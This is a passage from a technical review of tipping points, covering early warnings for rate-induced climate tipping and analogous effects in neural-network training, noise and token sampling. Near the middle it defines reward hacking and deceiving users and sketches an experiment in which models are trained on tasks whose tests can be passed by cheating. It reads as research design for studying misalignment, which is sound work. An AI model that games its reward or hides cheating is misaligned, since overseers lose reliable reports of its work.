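Without examples, TipPFN scored below chance on two of the four rate-induced systems. In the AMOC model, the run that did not tip received the higher risk score about three times out of four. Two examples raised TipPFN's score on this model to 0.91, so what it learned from bifurcations did not carry over to this system until it had other runs to compare with the record. For the real AMOC, such runs are available only from climate models, which may be wrong. The comparison also includes no system that tips through noise alone.

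The low scores for Huang and colleagues' network are not a fair measure of its performance. The network needs at least 500 time steps, but TipPFN's windows had at most 128, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch or pad the records.

*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2024) instead predicts the value of the forcing at which a system tips. Its network receives past values of both the forcing and the system's state, and its average error was about 9% in models it was not trained on. This is useful before a bifurcation, but in R-tipping there is no such value to predict.

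### Adding the forcing to the analysis

Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, look for the point at which a simple description of the system stops working. Koopman theory describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule that acts on many functions of its state. In practice, researchers can keep only a limited number of these functions, and the paper uses the resulting prediction error as the warning signal.

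For R-tipping, the team includes the forcing in the rule. They prove that if the rule describes the system's recovery well, the error must grow when the equilibrium moves in ways the rule does not capture. Noise and other factors can also increase the error. In simple models of R-tipping, the new indicator separated tipping from non-tipping runs better than variance or autocorrelation did.

The test on the AMOC box model was easier than it looks, because the forcing changed at different speeds in the runs that tipped and the runs that didn't. The indicator receives the forcing as an input, so part of its success may reflect that difference. In this model, the indicator also rose abruptly only near the threshold.

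The hardest test used the ten NASA-GISS climate simulations in which two runs collapsed under identical emissions. The indicator rose markedly around the year 2150 in those two runs and stayed comparatively low in the other eight. Nathaniel and colleagues used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the forcing, which an earlier study of the same ten runs had linked to the collapse. They found some other forcing variables much less informative. The result is promising, but two collapses and a variable chosen in hindsight give little indication of the error rate on a new simulation. Nathaniel and colleagues also acknowledge that a rise is hard to interpret without runs that did not tip for comparison, and the real ocean provides only one run.

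### Distance to a moving threshold

If a reliable model of the system exists, researchers can calculate directly which side of the threshold the system is on. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026) tested this approach in the three-box ocean model in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*. The threshold between recovery and collapse moves while the forcing changes. They found it by running the equations backwards in time from the basin boundary that contains the edge state after the forcing has ended. The warning signal is the distance between the current state and this threshold, positive on one side and negative on the other.

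In one example, freshwater input increases for 100 years, stays at its peak for 300 and decreases for 200. Without noise, the circulation recovers, but it collapses if the peak lasts 400 years instead. The two scenarios are identical for the first 400 years, so no analysis of past data could distinguish them before then. The threshold nevertheless differs from the start, because its position depends on future forcing.

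The team then added noise to the 300-year scenario and compared 100 runs that collapsed with 100 that recovered. After the initial rise, no indicator predicted the outcome better than chance. The distance to the threshold had some predictive skill by year 300 and separated the two groups almost perfectly by year 400, when the fresh water began to decrease. The recovery rate's predictive skill stayed close to chance throughout and was worse than chance at the end.

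The salinity of the northern Atlantic performed nearly as well as the distance when the alarm level was varied optimally over time. But an operator would normally have to fix the level in advance, and salinity did much worse with a fixed level. The distance has a natural alarm level of zero.

This is the best-founded warning for R-tipping, but it was also tested under the most favourable conditions. Ritchie and colleagues used the same equations to generate the data and calculate the threshold, so the model was exactly right. For the real AMOC, an error in the model would move the threshold. The warning may be most useful for comparing plans, because changing the future forcing in the calculation shows whether an earlier reversal would return the system to the safe side of the threshold.

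### What each method has to know

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Tipping for which it has shown skill |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and autocorrelation | a long record, slow and steady forcing, weak noise | B |
| Zhuge and colleagues' network | past values of the forcing | B |
| Huang and colleagues' networks | many simulations of a similar system, and the time left before tipping | R with noise |
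| TipPFN | one record for B-tipping; usually labelled runs of the same system for R-tipping | B and R |
| Koopman indicator | the relevant forcing, and runs that did not tip for comparison | B and R |
| Distance to the moving threshold | the system's equations, its present state and the future forcing | R with noise |

Tests on real measurements are fewer, and their results are less consistent. Zhuge and colleagues predicted the light level at which a laboratory population of cyanobacteria would collapse, with an average error of about 4%. Given two examples, TipPFN scored 0.82 on recordings of epileptic seizures and 0.83 on extinctions of water fleas. But on recordings from Bonciolini and colleagues' gas burner, it scored 0.52, with or without examples. Sevinchan and colleagues report better results there with other settings and with example runs that had tipped. They also applied TipPFN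 to the 1996 blackout in western North America, where it indicated instability two minutes before the failure became apparent, but this was a single event, chosen because the blackout was known to have happened. None of these cases is a confirmed example of R-tipping.

Du Plessis and colleagues' overview gives further reasons for caution. Learned predictors remain prone to false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data. Some assign a probability of 100% well before tipping, which makes little sense if people can still change the forcing. Filling gaps in the data, smoothing them and merging records from different instruments can also mislead, because each step alters variance and autocorrelation. For real climate tipping, nobody can check whether a stated uncertainty is accurate until the event has occurred. The relation between slow recovery and an approaching bifurcation holds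 in real systems that meet its conditions, but error rates measured in simulations do not necessarily apply to those systems.

### Setting limits without a warning

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to decide, act and see the effect. When it is likely to come too late, people can instead measure the quantities that determine the risk and keep the forcing slow. They can estimate the recovery rate k by disturbing the system slightly and timing its return, then calculate the noise strength σ from σ² = 2k × variance. The distance to the threshold is the hardest quantity to estimate and usually requires a model.

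Suppose a system recovers at k = 0.1 per year, its fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the threshold is 8 units away. If the hillside has the same shape as in the worked example, the equilibrium's maximum speed at which the system can follow it indefinitely is a quarter of k times the distance, or 0.2 units a year. If the equilibrium is still, Kramers' formula gives an average escape time of about 2.7 million years. If it moves at half the maximum speed, the average escape time falls to about 4,000 years, a risk of roughly 2.6% per century.

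The accuracy of these figures depends on the assumed shape of the hillside and the estimated distance. If the distance is poorly known, it is safer to change the forcing in small steps and pause between them. In one dimension, a step that moves the equilibrium by less than its distance from the threshold cannot cause R-tipping at any speed, and the pause lets the lag shrink before the next step. In systems with several variables, the pause has to be long enough for the slowest relevant variable to adjust, which in the peat model is the carbon store.

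## Training experiments: does the speed of a schedule change the outcome?

A neural network in training also moves downhill in a landscape while people change the conditions. Its state is its full set of *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The height of the landscape is the *loss*, which measures how wrong the output is on the training data. *Gradient descent* changes the weights in small downhill steps, and the *learning rate* sets how large a step is for a given slope. Engineers choose the learning rate, the data and how fast both change, so they can repeat a run with a faster or slower schedule.

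### Four conditions for R-tipping

A training experiment has to meet four conditions to demonstrate R-tipping:

1. All runs start from the same state and end under the same settings.
2. Only the speed of the change between those settings differs.
3. At every setting along the way, the old solution is stable if that setting stays fixed.
4. The outcomes still differ after all runs have had time to settle under the final settings.

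If an experiment fails the third condition, a bifurcation could have caused the difference. If it fails the fourth, one run may simply be behind the other and catch up later.

These conditions are hard to meet in ordinary training. A slower schedule usually changes the amount of training too. For example, in a run of fixed length, extending a linear rise in the learning rate from 1,000 to 3,000 steps removes the equivalent of 1,000 steps at the full rate. Training also normally starts from random weights, far from any valley floor, so at first the network has no attractor to track.

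### Warmup and the moving stability limit

Most large training runs begin with *warmup*, in which the learning rate η rises from near zero to its peak. Suppose the network is a distance x from a valley floor with curvature h, so the slope is hx. One step of gradient descent changes x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

The distance to the valley floor shrinks only if ηh, the learning rate times the curvature, is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the floor and lands further away on the other side. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2/h to be stable, and training can raise this limit by moving the network to a flatter region, where h is smaller.

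Suppose that the curvature h falls linearly from 100 to 20 over the first 1,000 steps and then stays constant. The limit on the learning rate, 2/h, then rises from 0.02 to 0.1. If the learning rate η rises linearly from 0 to 0.08 over 2,000 steps, ηh never exceeds 1.6. If it rises that far in 200 steps, ηh passes 2 at about step 52, reaches 6.7 at step 200 and stays above 2 until about step 938. The shortest warmup that reaches 0.08 without exceeding the limit takes 1,250 steps. A warmup to 0.04 needs at least 625 steps, so in both cases the learning rate can rise by at most 0.000064 per step.

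The fast ramp crosses a moving bifurcation, although the result looks like a critical rate. With the learning rate and curvature both fixed at their values at step 200, the valley floor is unstable, so the example fails the third condition. The classification depends on what counts as part of the system, as it did for the fresh water in the ocean model. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) found in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* that curvature early in training is bounded by a linear function of how far the loss is above its optimum. If curvature is therefore treated as part of the network's state, it falls because the network learns, and a fast warmup resembles the compost bomb because this protective fall has too little time to happen. The resemblance is incomplete, since a network with random weights was never in the stable state that it would have to track.

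Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, varied warmup length and peak learning rate separately in image classifiers and small language models. Longer warmups let the networks train at higher peak rates without failing. When training was not close to failing, final accuracy depended mainly on the peak rate and hardly on warmup length. Raising the learning rate past the stability limit was often harmless, because the loss spiked only temporarily and the weights moved to a flatter region of the loss surface, where that rate was stable.

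Some runs using Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, never recovered. When the learning rate rose too far too early, some layers often ended up outputting zero, which left no gradient to follow, and training stopped. A longer warmup to the same peak could prevent this. The difference is permanent, so these runs meet the fourth condition, but the learning rate had crossed the stability limit on the way to its peak.

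Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in larger language models, with 93 and 170 million weights, in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*. Curvature jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. With a warmup of only 16 steps, progress stalled around the end of the warmup at every peak learning rate they tried. Over an eightfold range of peak rates, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak, as the shortest safe warmup does in the example above, but this proportionality did not hold at a still higher peak.

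A slow ramp does not guarantee that training stays clear of the limit. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), a language model was trained at a constant learning rate, and the curvature of its loss rose steadily until it reached the limit, then hovered around it. Ordinary training can thus reach a bifurcation without any change in the schedule, which makes the third condition particularly hard to meet.

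### Differences in loss that outlast the warmup

Topollai and Choromanska (2026) came closer to isolating speed in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*. They trained language models with 60 to 350 million weights, varied the length of the warmup and then kept the learning rate constant at the same peak. At high peak rates, a run with a longer warmup could do worse at first than one with a shorter warmup but better by the end. The ranking reversed only after both warmups had finished. With 100 million weights and a peak rate of 0.002, the loss after a million updates was 3.402 with a warmup of 1,000 updates and 3.338 with a warmup of about 126,000.

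Topollai and Choromanska reproduce the reversal in a model with only one valley, so it can happen without two runs being in different valleys, even though it looks that way. The model's valley is shallow in one direction and steep in another. In the shallow direction, a warmup step does less than a step at the full rate, so a long warmup delays progress. In the steep direction, if ηh is 1.99 at the peak rate, each step at that rate overshoots the valley floor and lands almost as far away on the other side, leaving 98% of the loss. During warmup, ηh passes through 1, where a single step lands on the floor, and an average warmup step leaves only about 13% of the loss. The longer warmup is therefore slower at first, but it removes an error that the peak rate would take a long time to remove.

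Both runs in this model approach the same minimum, so the gap eventually closes and no tipping occurs. A gap in loss can therefore last for hundreds of thousands of updates without meeting the fourth condition. Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup length matters little. Topollai and Choromanska agree for moderate peak rates, but their best runs of 128,000 updates combined high peak rates with warmups of 30,000 to 50,000 updates.

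Other evidence also favours catching up over tipping. Subramanian, Ganapathiraman and Barrett (2024), in *Hop, skip, jump to Convergence*, studied "SkipLR", a switch of learning rate at a set point in training. They found that the loss curves of runs with the same initial weights drew closer together after the switch, both in theory for simple cases and in experiments on large language models. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* reports that the effects of schedules on large models closely match a bound from convex optimisation, which concerns landscapes without separate valleys. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, found that the shape of the final fall in learning rate does affect the quality of the model, but explaining the effects of schedules on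 loss has not so far required a second attractor.

Networks with equal losses can still have learned different solutions, so it helps to compare their internal features too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared warmups of 715 and 1,430 steps to the same peak learning rate, using a crosscoder, a tool that finds internal features shared by different stages of training. These features changed at the same times in both runs, although the loss at the point of fastest change differed by 0.52. This is a rare test of how speed affects something other than loss, but the two speeds differed only by a factor of two.

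### Thresholds in size and thresholds in speed

The size of a learning rate can determine what kind of solution a network finds. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), small networks learned to hold information over a delay either by changing very slowly or by running through a repeating cycle, and the learning rate and the length of the delay affected which one they found. Yang, Poggio and colleagues proved in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* that above a critical learning rate, separate neurons can merge, which irreversibly reduces what the network can express. These results are not evidence of R-tipping, because they don't concern how fast the learning rate changes.

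*When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) does find a threshold that depends on speed. It studies networks whose output stays the same if all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor. *Weight decay*, written λ here, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so even a constant learning rate becomes larger relative to the weights. The threshold compares this shrinkage with the change in learning rate from one step to the next:

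B = η_next / [η(1 − λη)(1 − λη_next)]

The effective steps can keep growing if B is above 1 and collapse if it is below 1. When λη is 0.0001, B equals 1 if the learning rate falls by about 0.02% per step. The experimenters then trained an image classifier with schedules that held B constant throughout, and its accuracy changed sharply with B.

This is strong evidence that the speed of a schedule can control training, but the runs fail the first condition because they end under different settings. The formula drives the learning rate towards zero when B stays below 1, and towards a positive value that depends on B when B stays above 1. A fairer test would bring all the runs to the same final learning rate and then keep training.

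### Gradual and abrupt changes of data

The training data can also act as the forcing. A network that learns one task after another may suffer *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes as losing performance on old tasks while learning new ones. It may also suffer *loss of plasticity*, a decline in its ability to learn anything new. Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly, so they cannot separate the effect of the switch's speed from that of its size.

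In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) varied how abruptly the training task changed. In one experiment, a small network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task assigned new random labels to the same images. The change happened either in one step or in stages as small as 2% of the transition. With one-step changes, accuracy began to drop noticeably around the twentieth task and had fallen to chance by the fiftieth. With the smallest stages, it stayed almost perfect, declining only slightly after the thirty-fifth task. Stages of intermediate size gave intermediate results. A small language model learning a series of ciphers showed the same pattern.

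Their explanation is close to R-tipping. An abrupt change of task moves the valley so far that the weights end up outside the basin they had settled in, and they may get stuck in a worse one. Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent avoids this if each stage is small enough that the weights' remaining distance from the old valley floor, plus the distance the floor moves, is less than the radius of the new basin. Training then brings the weights close to the new floor before the next stage begins. This is the same procedure as moving a forcing in small steps and pausing after each.

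The experiment meets the first condition, since both versions pass through the same sequence of tasks and the damage lasts long enough to impair dozens of later tasks. It is less certain that the versions differed only in speed. Halfway through each gradual change of labels, the training target gives every label equal probability for every image, so the network has to unlearn its old answers before it learns new ones. This unlearning might protect the network regardless of how gradual the change is. The version with only two stages is a partial check, because it includes a period at this halfway point. It reduced the damage but did not prevent it, so unlearning alone probably explains only part of the benefit. The gradual version of the cipher experiment avoids this problem by mixing examples from both tasks instead.

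The third condition remains open because the proof assumes that the valley survives each stage with nearly the same shape, and nobody has shown that it does in these networks. Liu and Mou found that gradual change kept the networks in less curved regions of the loss surface, which is consistent with the explanation but does not locate a basin boundary.

Abrupt changes are not always harmful. In another of their experiments, which rearranged the pixels of images, abrupt changes reduced accuracy by only about 10% over 100 tasks. Larger image networks trained with a standard penalty on large weights kept their ability to learn random labels despite abrupt changes. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on a sequence of tasks with abrupt switches and found later tasks only mildly harder to fit. It restarted the optimiser and its warmup at every switch and was not designed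 to imitate a long series of tasks, so it shows that abrupt changes can have mild effects but does not rule out that gradual changes would make a difference.

### Learners that follow one another

Some training methods have two learners, one of which has to keep up with the other. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* chooses actions and receives rewards, and a second network, the *critic*, often estimates how much reward the policy will get. The correct estimate changes whenever the policy does, so the critic follows a moving equilibrium. A reward model trained to judge a language model's answers has the same problem when the language model starts to write new kinds of answers.

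*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) examined a related case, a network that learns the value of each action and whose choices affect what data it receives next. The network's error rose as it took in new information and fell as it consolidated what it had learned. The paper concludes that data often change faster than a network can adapt. This is evidence of lag, but it can't establish a critical rate because the experiment didn't compare different speeds of change.

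Experiments on language models measure lag more directly. In these experiments, a model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the learner updates the weights. Waiting for the longest answers leaves processors idle, so many systems let the learner continue while an older copy of the model writes the next answers. *GAC* (2026) varied only the number of updates by which the copy lagged behind. Training was stable without a lag, but it collapsed at around update 220 with a lag of 8 updates, around update 150 with a lag of 16, and around update 130 with a lag of 32. A test that ended at update 200 would therefore have missed the collapse at a lag of 8. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

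Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* why a limit measured in updates cannot be universal. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, on mathematics problems using GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. They varied both the learning rate and how often the older copy received the latest weights. The table gives the update at which training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

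| Learning rate | Copy refreshed every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the learning rate multiplied by the refresh interval. All runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 millionths, and all collapsed when it was at least 3.2 millionths. Further runs of the larger model showed that the boundary lies between 2.56 and 3.2 millionths. The product approximates how far the learner can move before the copy catches up, just as the lag behind a sliding valley is speed multiplied by recovery time.

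The learning rate alone determines *when* an unstable run collapses. Runs collapsed once the learning rate, added up over all updates, reached 32 millionths. At a refresh interval of 16, cutting the learning rate to a fifth only delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 160, while cutting it to a tenth prevented it. The agreement in the table is exact partly because the team could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh. In an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the timing depended on the learning rate in the same way, but the total at collapse was twice as large. In runs near the boundary, the most obvious warning sign, successive updates that point in increasingly similar directions, appeared only shortly before collapse.

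Other results are more consistent with this picture than with a fixed limit on lag. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that training collapsed on data 10 updates old, even with a strong correction for the data's age, and attributes the collapse to updates dominated by a few samples. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that larger permitted lags slowed early learning. It also distinguishes lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from lag that builds up while the finished answer waits to be used.

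*DORA* (2026) found almost no loss of quality when it limited the lag to 3 updates. Older answers passed the checks less often (55.6% versus 58.9%), but only because harder problems take longer to answer and so are more likely to overlap with an update. The gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. However, these results only measure answer quality, which can stay high for a long time in a run that later collapses.

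These collapses share a mechanism with R-tipping but are not clean examples of it. Song and colleagues kept the learning rate and refresh interval constant throughout each run, so the runs still had different settings at the end. Their model of the collapse also contains a bifurcation, a point at which a self-sustaining drift becomes possible. The steady lag behind the sliding valley vanished at a similar point, but an outside forcing moved that valley. Here the forcing depends on the system's state, because old answers alter the learner's own next steps. In an informative follow-up, researchers would wait until a run had collapsed and then refresh the copy after every update. If that run stayed collapsed while a run that had always had fresh data stayed healthy, the two would differ permanently even though their final settings were the same.

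### From loss to behaviour

| Experiment | Main obstacle to calling it R-tipping | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Barkeshli, warmup | the learning rate crosses a stability limit | loss and accuracy |
| Topollai and Choromanska, warmup | one valley is enough to explain the gap | loss |
| *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* | final learning rates differ | accuracy |
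| Liu and Mou, change of task | nobody has shown that the old valley survives | ability to learn new tasks |
| Song and colleagues, old data | final settings differ | reward and accuracy |

None of these experiments measured misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, or *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. A model that hacks its reward scores well while doing the intended task badly. In Song and colleagues' collapsing runs, by contrast, both the reward and the accuracy on separate problems fell, and the models lost an ability rather than acquiring a new aim. Measuring loss is not a substitute for measuring behaviour, because two models can predict text equally well on average and still behave differently in the rare situations that matter for safety.

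No published study appears to have varied only the speed of a training change and then measured such behaviour, but existing methods make the experiment feasible. A team could start from a language model that solves programming tasks honestly, then introduce tasks whose automatic tests a program can pass by cheating. The share of these tasks would rise from zero to one half, either at once or over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 updates. If every ramp had its midpoint at the same update, all runs would have included the same number of exploitable tasks by the end. The learning rate would stay constant, and the model would always train on fresh answers.

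All runs would then continue with the share at one half, for several times as long as the slowest ramp. The team would measure how often each model cheats on new tasks, and whether it admits to cheating when asked. If the cheating rates converged during this period, as the loss curves did in the SkipLR study, the speed of the ramp would have affected the path of training but not the outcome.

Even if the difference lasts, the team would still need to check the third condition, because honest solutions might stop being stable once cheating earns enough reward, which would be B-tipping. To test this, the team could take honest models from the slowest ramp, hold the share of exploitable tasks fixed at several values between zero and one half, and briefly train each model on examples of cheating. If honesty is stable at a given share, the model should return to it when ordinary training resumes.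 A penalty for detected cheating could help make honesty stable.

To save compute, one can first compare only the abrupt switch and the slowest ramp. If they lead to different behaviour, runs at speeds in between can locate the critical rate. Each speed needs several runs with different random seeds, because *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) found that at high learning rates even networks with almost identical initial weights drift apart exponentially.

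## Chance in AI systems: random seeds, gradient noise and sampled words

Two training runs with the same schedule can end differently because the initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. A trained language model's word choices are also partly random. Most of the resulting differences are ordinary variance. N-tipping occurs only when noise moves a system from a stable state, to which it would return after small disturbances, into another lasting state. The clearest sign is that the time to escape the first state rises steeply as the noise weakens. A system that had not yet settled would not show this rise, because it has no barrier to cross.

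### Gradient noise as a temperature

Computing the slope of the loss from every training example would make each update very slow. Engineers therefore use *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average, but each batch misses by a random amount. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, describe an update that, in the notation used here, changes a weight w to

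w − ηg + η√(v/B)·ξ

Here η is the learning rate, g is the slope averaged over all examples, and v is the variance of the slope across examples. B is the number of examples in a batch, and ξ is a random draw from a bell curve with variance 1. Over many small updates, the update rule becomes the equation for a ball in a valley with noise of strength σ² = (η/B)v, if time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

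The ratio η/B therefore acts as a rough temperature. Halving the learning rate reduces the noise as much as doubling the batch size does, a trade-off that engineers had already noticed. If v were the same everywhere, Kramers' formula would apply directly, and its exponent would be proportional to the batch size. Doubling the batch size could then raise the exponential factor in the average wait from 22,000 to 485 million.

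Park and colleagues trained small networks at many temperatures and with different spreads of initial weights. At moderate settings the networks learned well. If the initial weights were too large, the neurons saturated and learning stalled. If the temperature was too high, fluctuations prevented the networks from learning. Like the double well with strong noise, these overheated networks had no settled state to escape from.

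But v differs between weights and changes as the network moves. If a network fits every training example perfectly, each example's slope is zero, so v is zero. The noise then vanishes at the valley floor, and the network cannot leave, however low the surrounding hills are.

A simple case shows how this changes Kramers' formula. Suppose that v is proportional to the loss L, v = cL, which is roughly true when the loss measures squared errors. The exponent has to add up the slope divided by the local noise along the whole climb, which gives

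(2B/ηc) × ln(L_top/L_floor)

With gradient noise, the wait to escape a valley depends on the ratio of the loss at the hilltop to the loss at the valley floor, rather than on the difference between them. If two valleys are both 0.1 deep, with floors at losses of 0.01 and 1, uniform noise would give the same exponent for both. Gradient noise makes the exponent about 25 times as large for the valley with the lower loss, so it tends to push networks out of poor solutions and leave them in good ones.

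When a network has many weights, its chance of escape also depends on the direction of the noise. It may cross a high barrier where the noise is strong more easily than a low barrier where the noise is weak. The equation also assumes that batch averages follow a bell curve. If a few unusual examples produce very large slopes, a single batch might push the network over a barrier, as in escape under heavy-tailed noise.

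Experiments from around 2020 offer an indirect test of escape from a valley. Researchers trained a network for a while, made two copies, and continued training them with the examples in different random orders. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Copies made early in training ended in different valleys, but copies made late ended in the same one, even though their weights were far apart. If gradient noise often drove settled networks over barriers, the late copies should have ended in different valleys too.

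This suggests that networks rarely escape their valley late in ordinary training, but it doesn't measure how long escape takes. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which also lowers the temperature. A direct test would hold the learning rate constant after a network had settled, vary only the batch size, and record how long each copy took to leave its valley.

### One changed weight

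Gradient noise acts throughout training, so the copying experiments cannot show how much a single small disturbance matters. To isolate that effect, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made one slight change to the weights of one copy, then trained both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order. They compared the final networks by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A rise in the middle, called a *loss barrier*, indicates that the networks are not in the same simple valley of the loss.

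Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier in a small image classifier. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with disturbances of size 10⁻⁷ in two image classifiers. Before a turning point in training, such a disturbance led to a different valley, and the two final networks disagreed on many test images. After that point, it had little effect. The turning point came around update 2,500 in one classifier and between updates 100 and 500 in the other.

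Two networks can look different just because the same neurons appear in a different order. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by reordering the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers remained. The networks' internal features also differed. A longer warmup and a wider, shallower network each reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they did not remove it.

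None of this is N-tipping, because the random order of examples was identical in both copies and the network had not settled when the disturbance arrived. The network was more like a ball near the top of a ridge, where a tiny push determines which valley it rolls into. N-tipping requires a system that returns after a small push. The later results are closer to this, since the network ended in the same valley after such a push.

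It is less certain that the valleys are separate. Even with a barrier on the straight line between two networks, there may be a curved route along which the loss stays low, and Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that most or all good solutions may be connected by such routes. The two networks could then be in different parts of one winding valley, with no barrier between them for noise to overcome.

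Sensitivity also doesn't always fall as training continues. Pretrained networks were far more stable than random ones when Kwok and colleagues trained them further on a new task. But for some language tasks, a model pretrained for 2 million updates was less stable than the same model pretrained for 20,000 or 200,000. A new task changes the loss landscape, so a network that had settled in the old landscape may start near a ridge in the new one.

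### Runs that split into two groups

The valley a network ends up in matters when it affects how the network behaves. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports such cases. The researchers varied only the *random seed*, the number from which a computer generates all the random choices in a run, including the initial weights and the order of examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models handled the longer numbers either well or badly, with few in between.

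Larger language models showed the same split. Zhao and colleagues took a model with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to new random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher.

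An average score hides a split between models that learned different rules. In a test of English grammar, models with three layers all scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned a different rule that fitted the training examples equally well. If 70 of 100 runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is also 70%, although no run scores close to that.

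Training one model per size is misleading in a different way. Suppose the chance of success rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the first fail and the second succeed, which would look like a sudden new ability. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average rose smoothly.

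The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the split is not just an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. The training loss, however, formed a single smooth group across the 80 seeds, so watching it alone would not have revealed that the models had learned different things.

Two groups of outcomes show that training has at least two possible end states, but not that noise moved any run from one to the other. Each seed gives the network different initial weights, so the runs may begin in different basins and never cross a boundary. The order of examples in the first few updates could also send runs into different basins, because networks are so sensitive at that stage. Escape would mean that a run settled in one group and later switched to the other.

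Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined copies of language models saved during training. The models had 14 to 410 million weights, and each size was trained with ten random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time and then jumped, often between copies saved 1,000 updates apart. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and no model lost the ability after learning it.

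A long wait of random length followed by a quick jump could be N-tipping or a slow crossing of a nearly flat region. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. Copying the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. In a simpler artificial task, biasing the model towards the correct pattern from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate. The missing pattern was clearly the bottleneck, but these results don't show whether noise had to carry the model over a barrier to find it.

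Varying the batch size could distinguish the two explanations. A team could copy one model shortly before its jump and continue training the copies at the same learning rate but with different batch sizes. Smaller batches should shorten the average wait enormously if the model has to escape over a barrier, but change it much less if the model is crossing a plateau.

### Single words that redirect an answer

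A network can still undergo N-tipping after training ends and its weights stop changing. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every step, to imitate a model nerve cell with two stable states, resting and firing repeatedly. With added noise, both the cell model and the trained network eventually switched from resting to firing. This switch was N-tipping, although the network was copying a system already known to have two stable states.

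A language model that writes an answer has a different source of noise. It calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how much a single pick can matter. They took one answer from GPT-3.5 and replaced each token in turn with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%. They then let the model finish the answer 30 times from each alternative and compared the conclusions.

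For one question about an actress, the model's most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the 34th token. There the model began to write the name Mia Sara in its reasoning, and almost all continuations from that point ended with Mia Sara. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome seemed minor. In one arithmetic problem, the likely result depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

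Bigelow and colleagues found that the likely conclusion changed abruptly at least once in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, but in none of the answers about coin flips. They also added up the risk at each token, much as one adds up a hazard rate during a ramp. On average, the model had a 13% chance of finishing an answer to a general-knowledge exam question without picking a token that would strongly shift the likely conclusion.

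These figures come from about 30 questions per task and a model that is several generations old. Newer models often reason at length before they answer and can correct an early mistake, so the rates may not apply to them.

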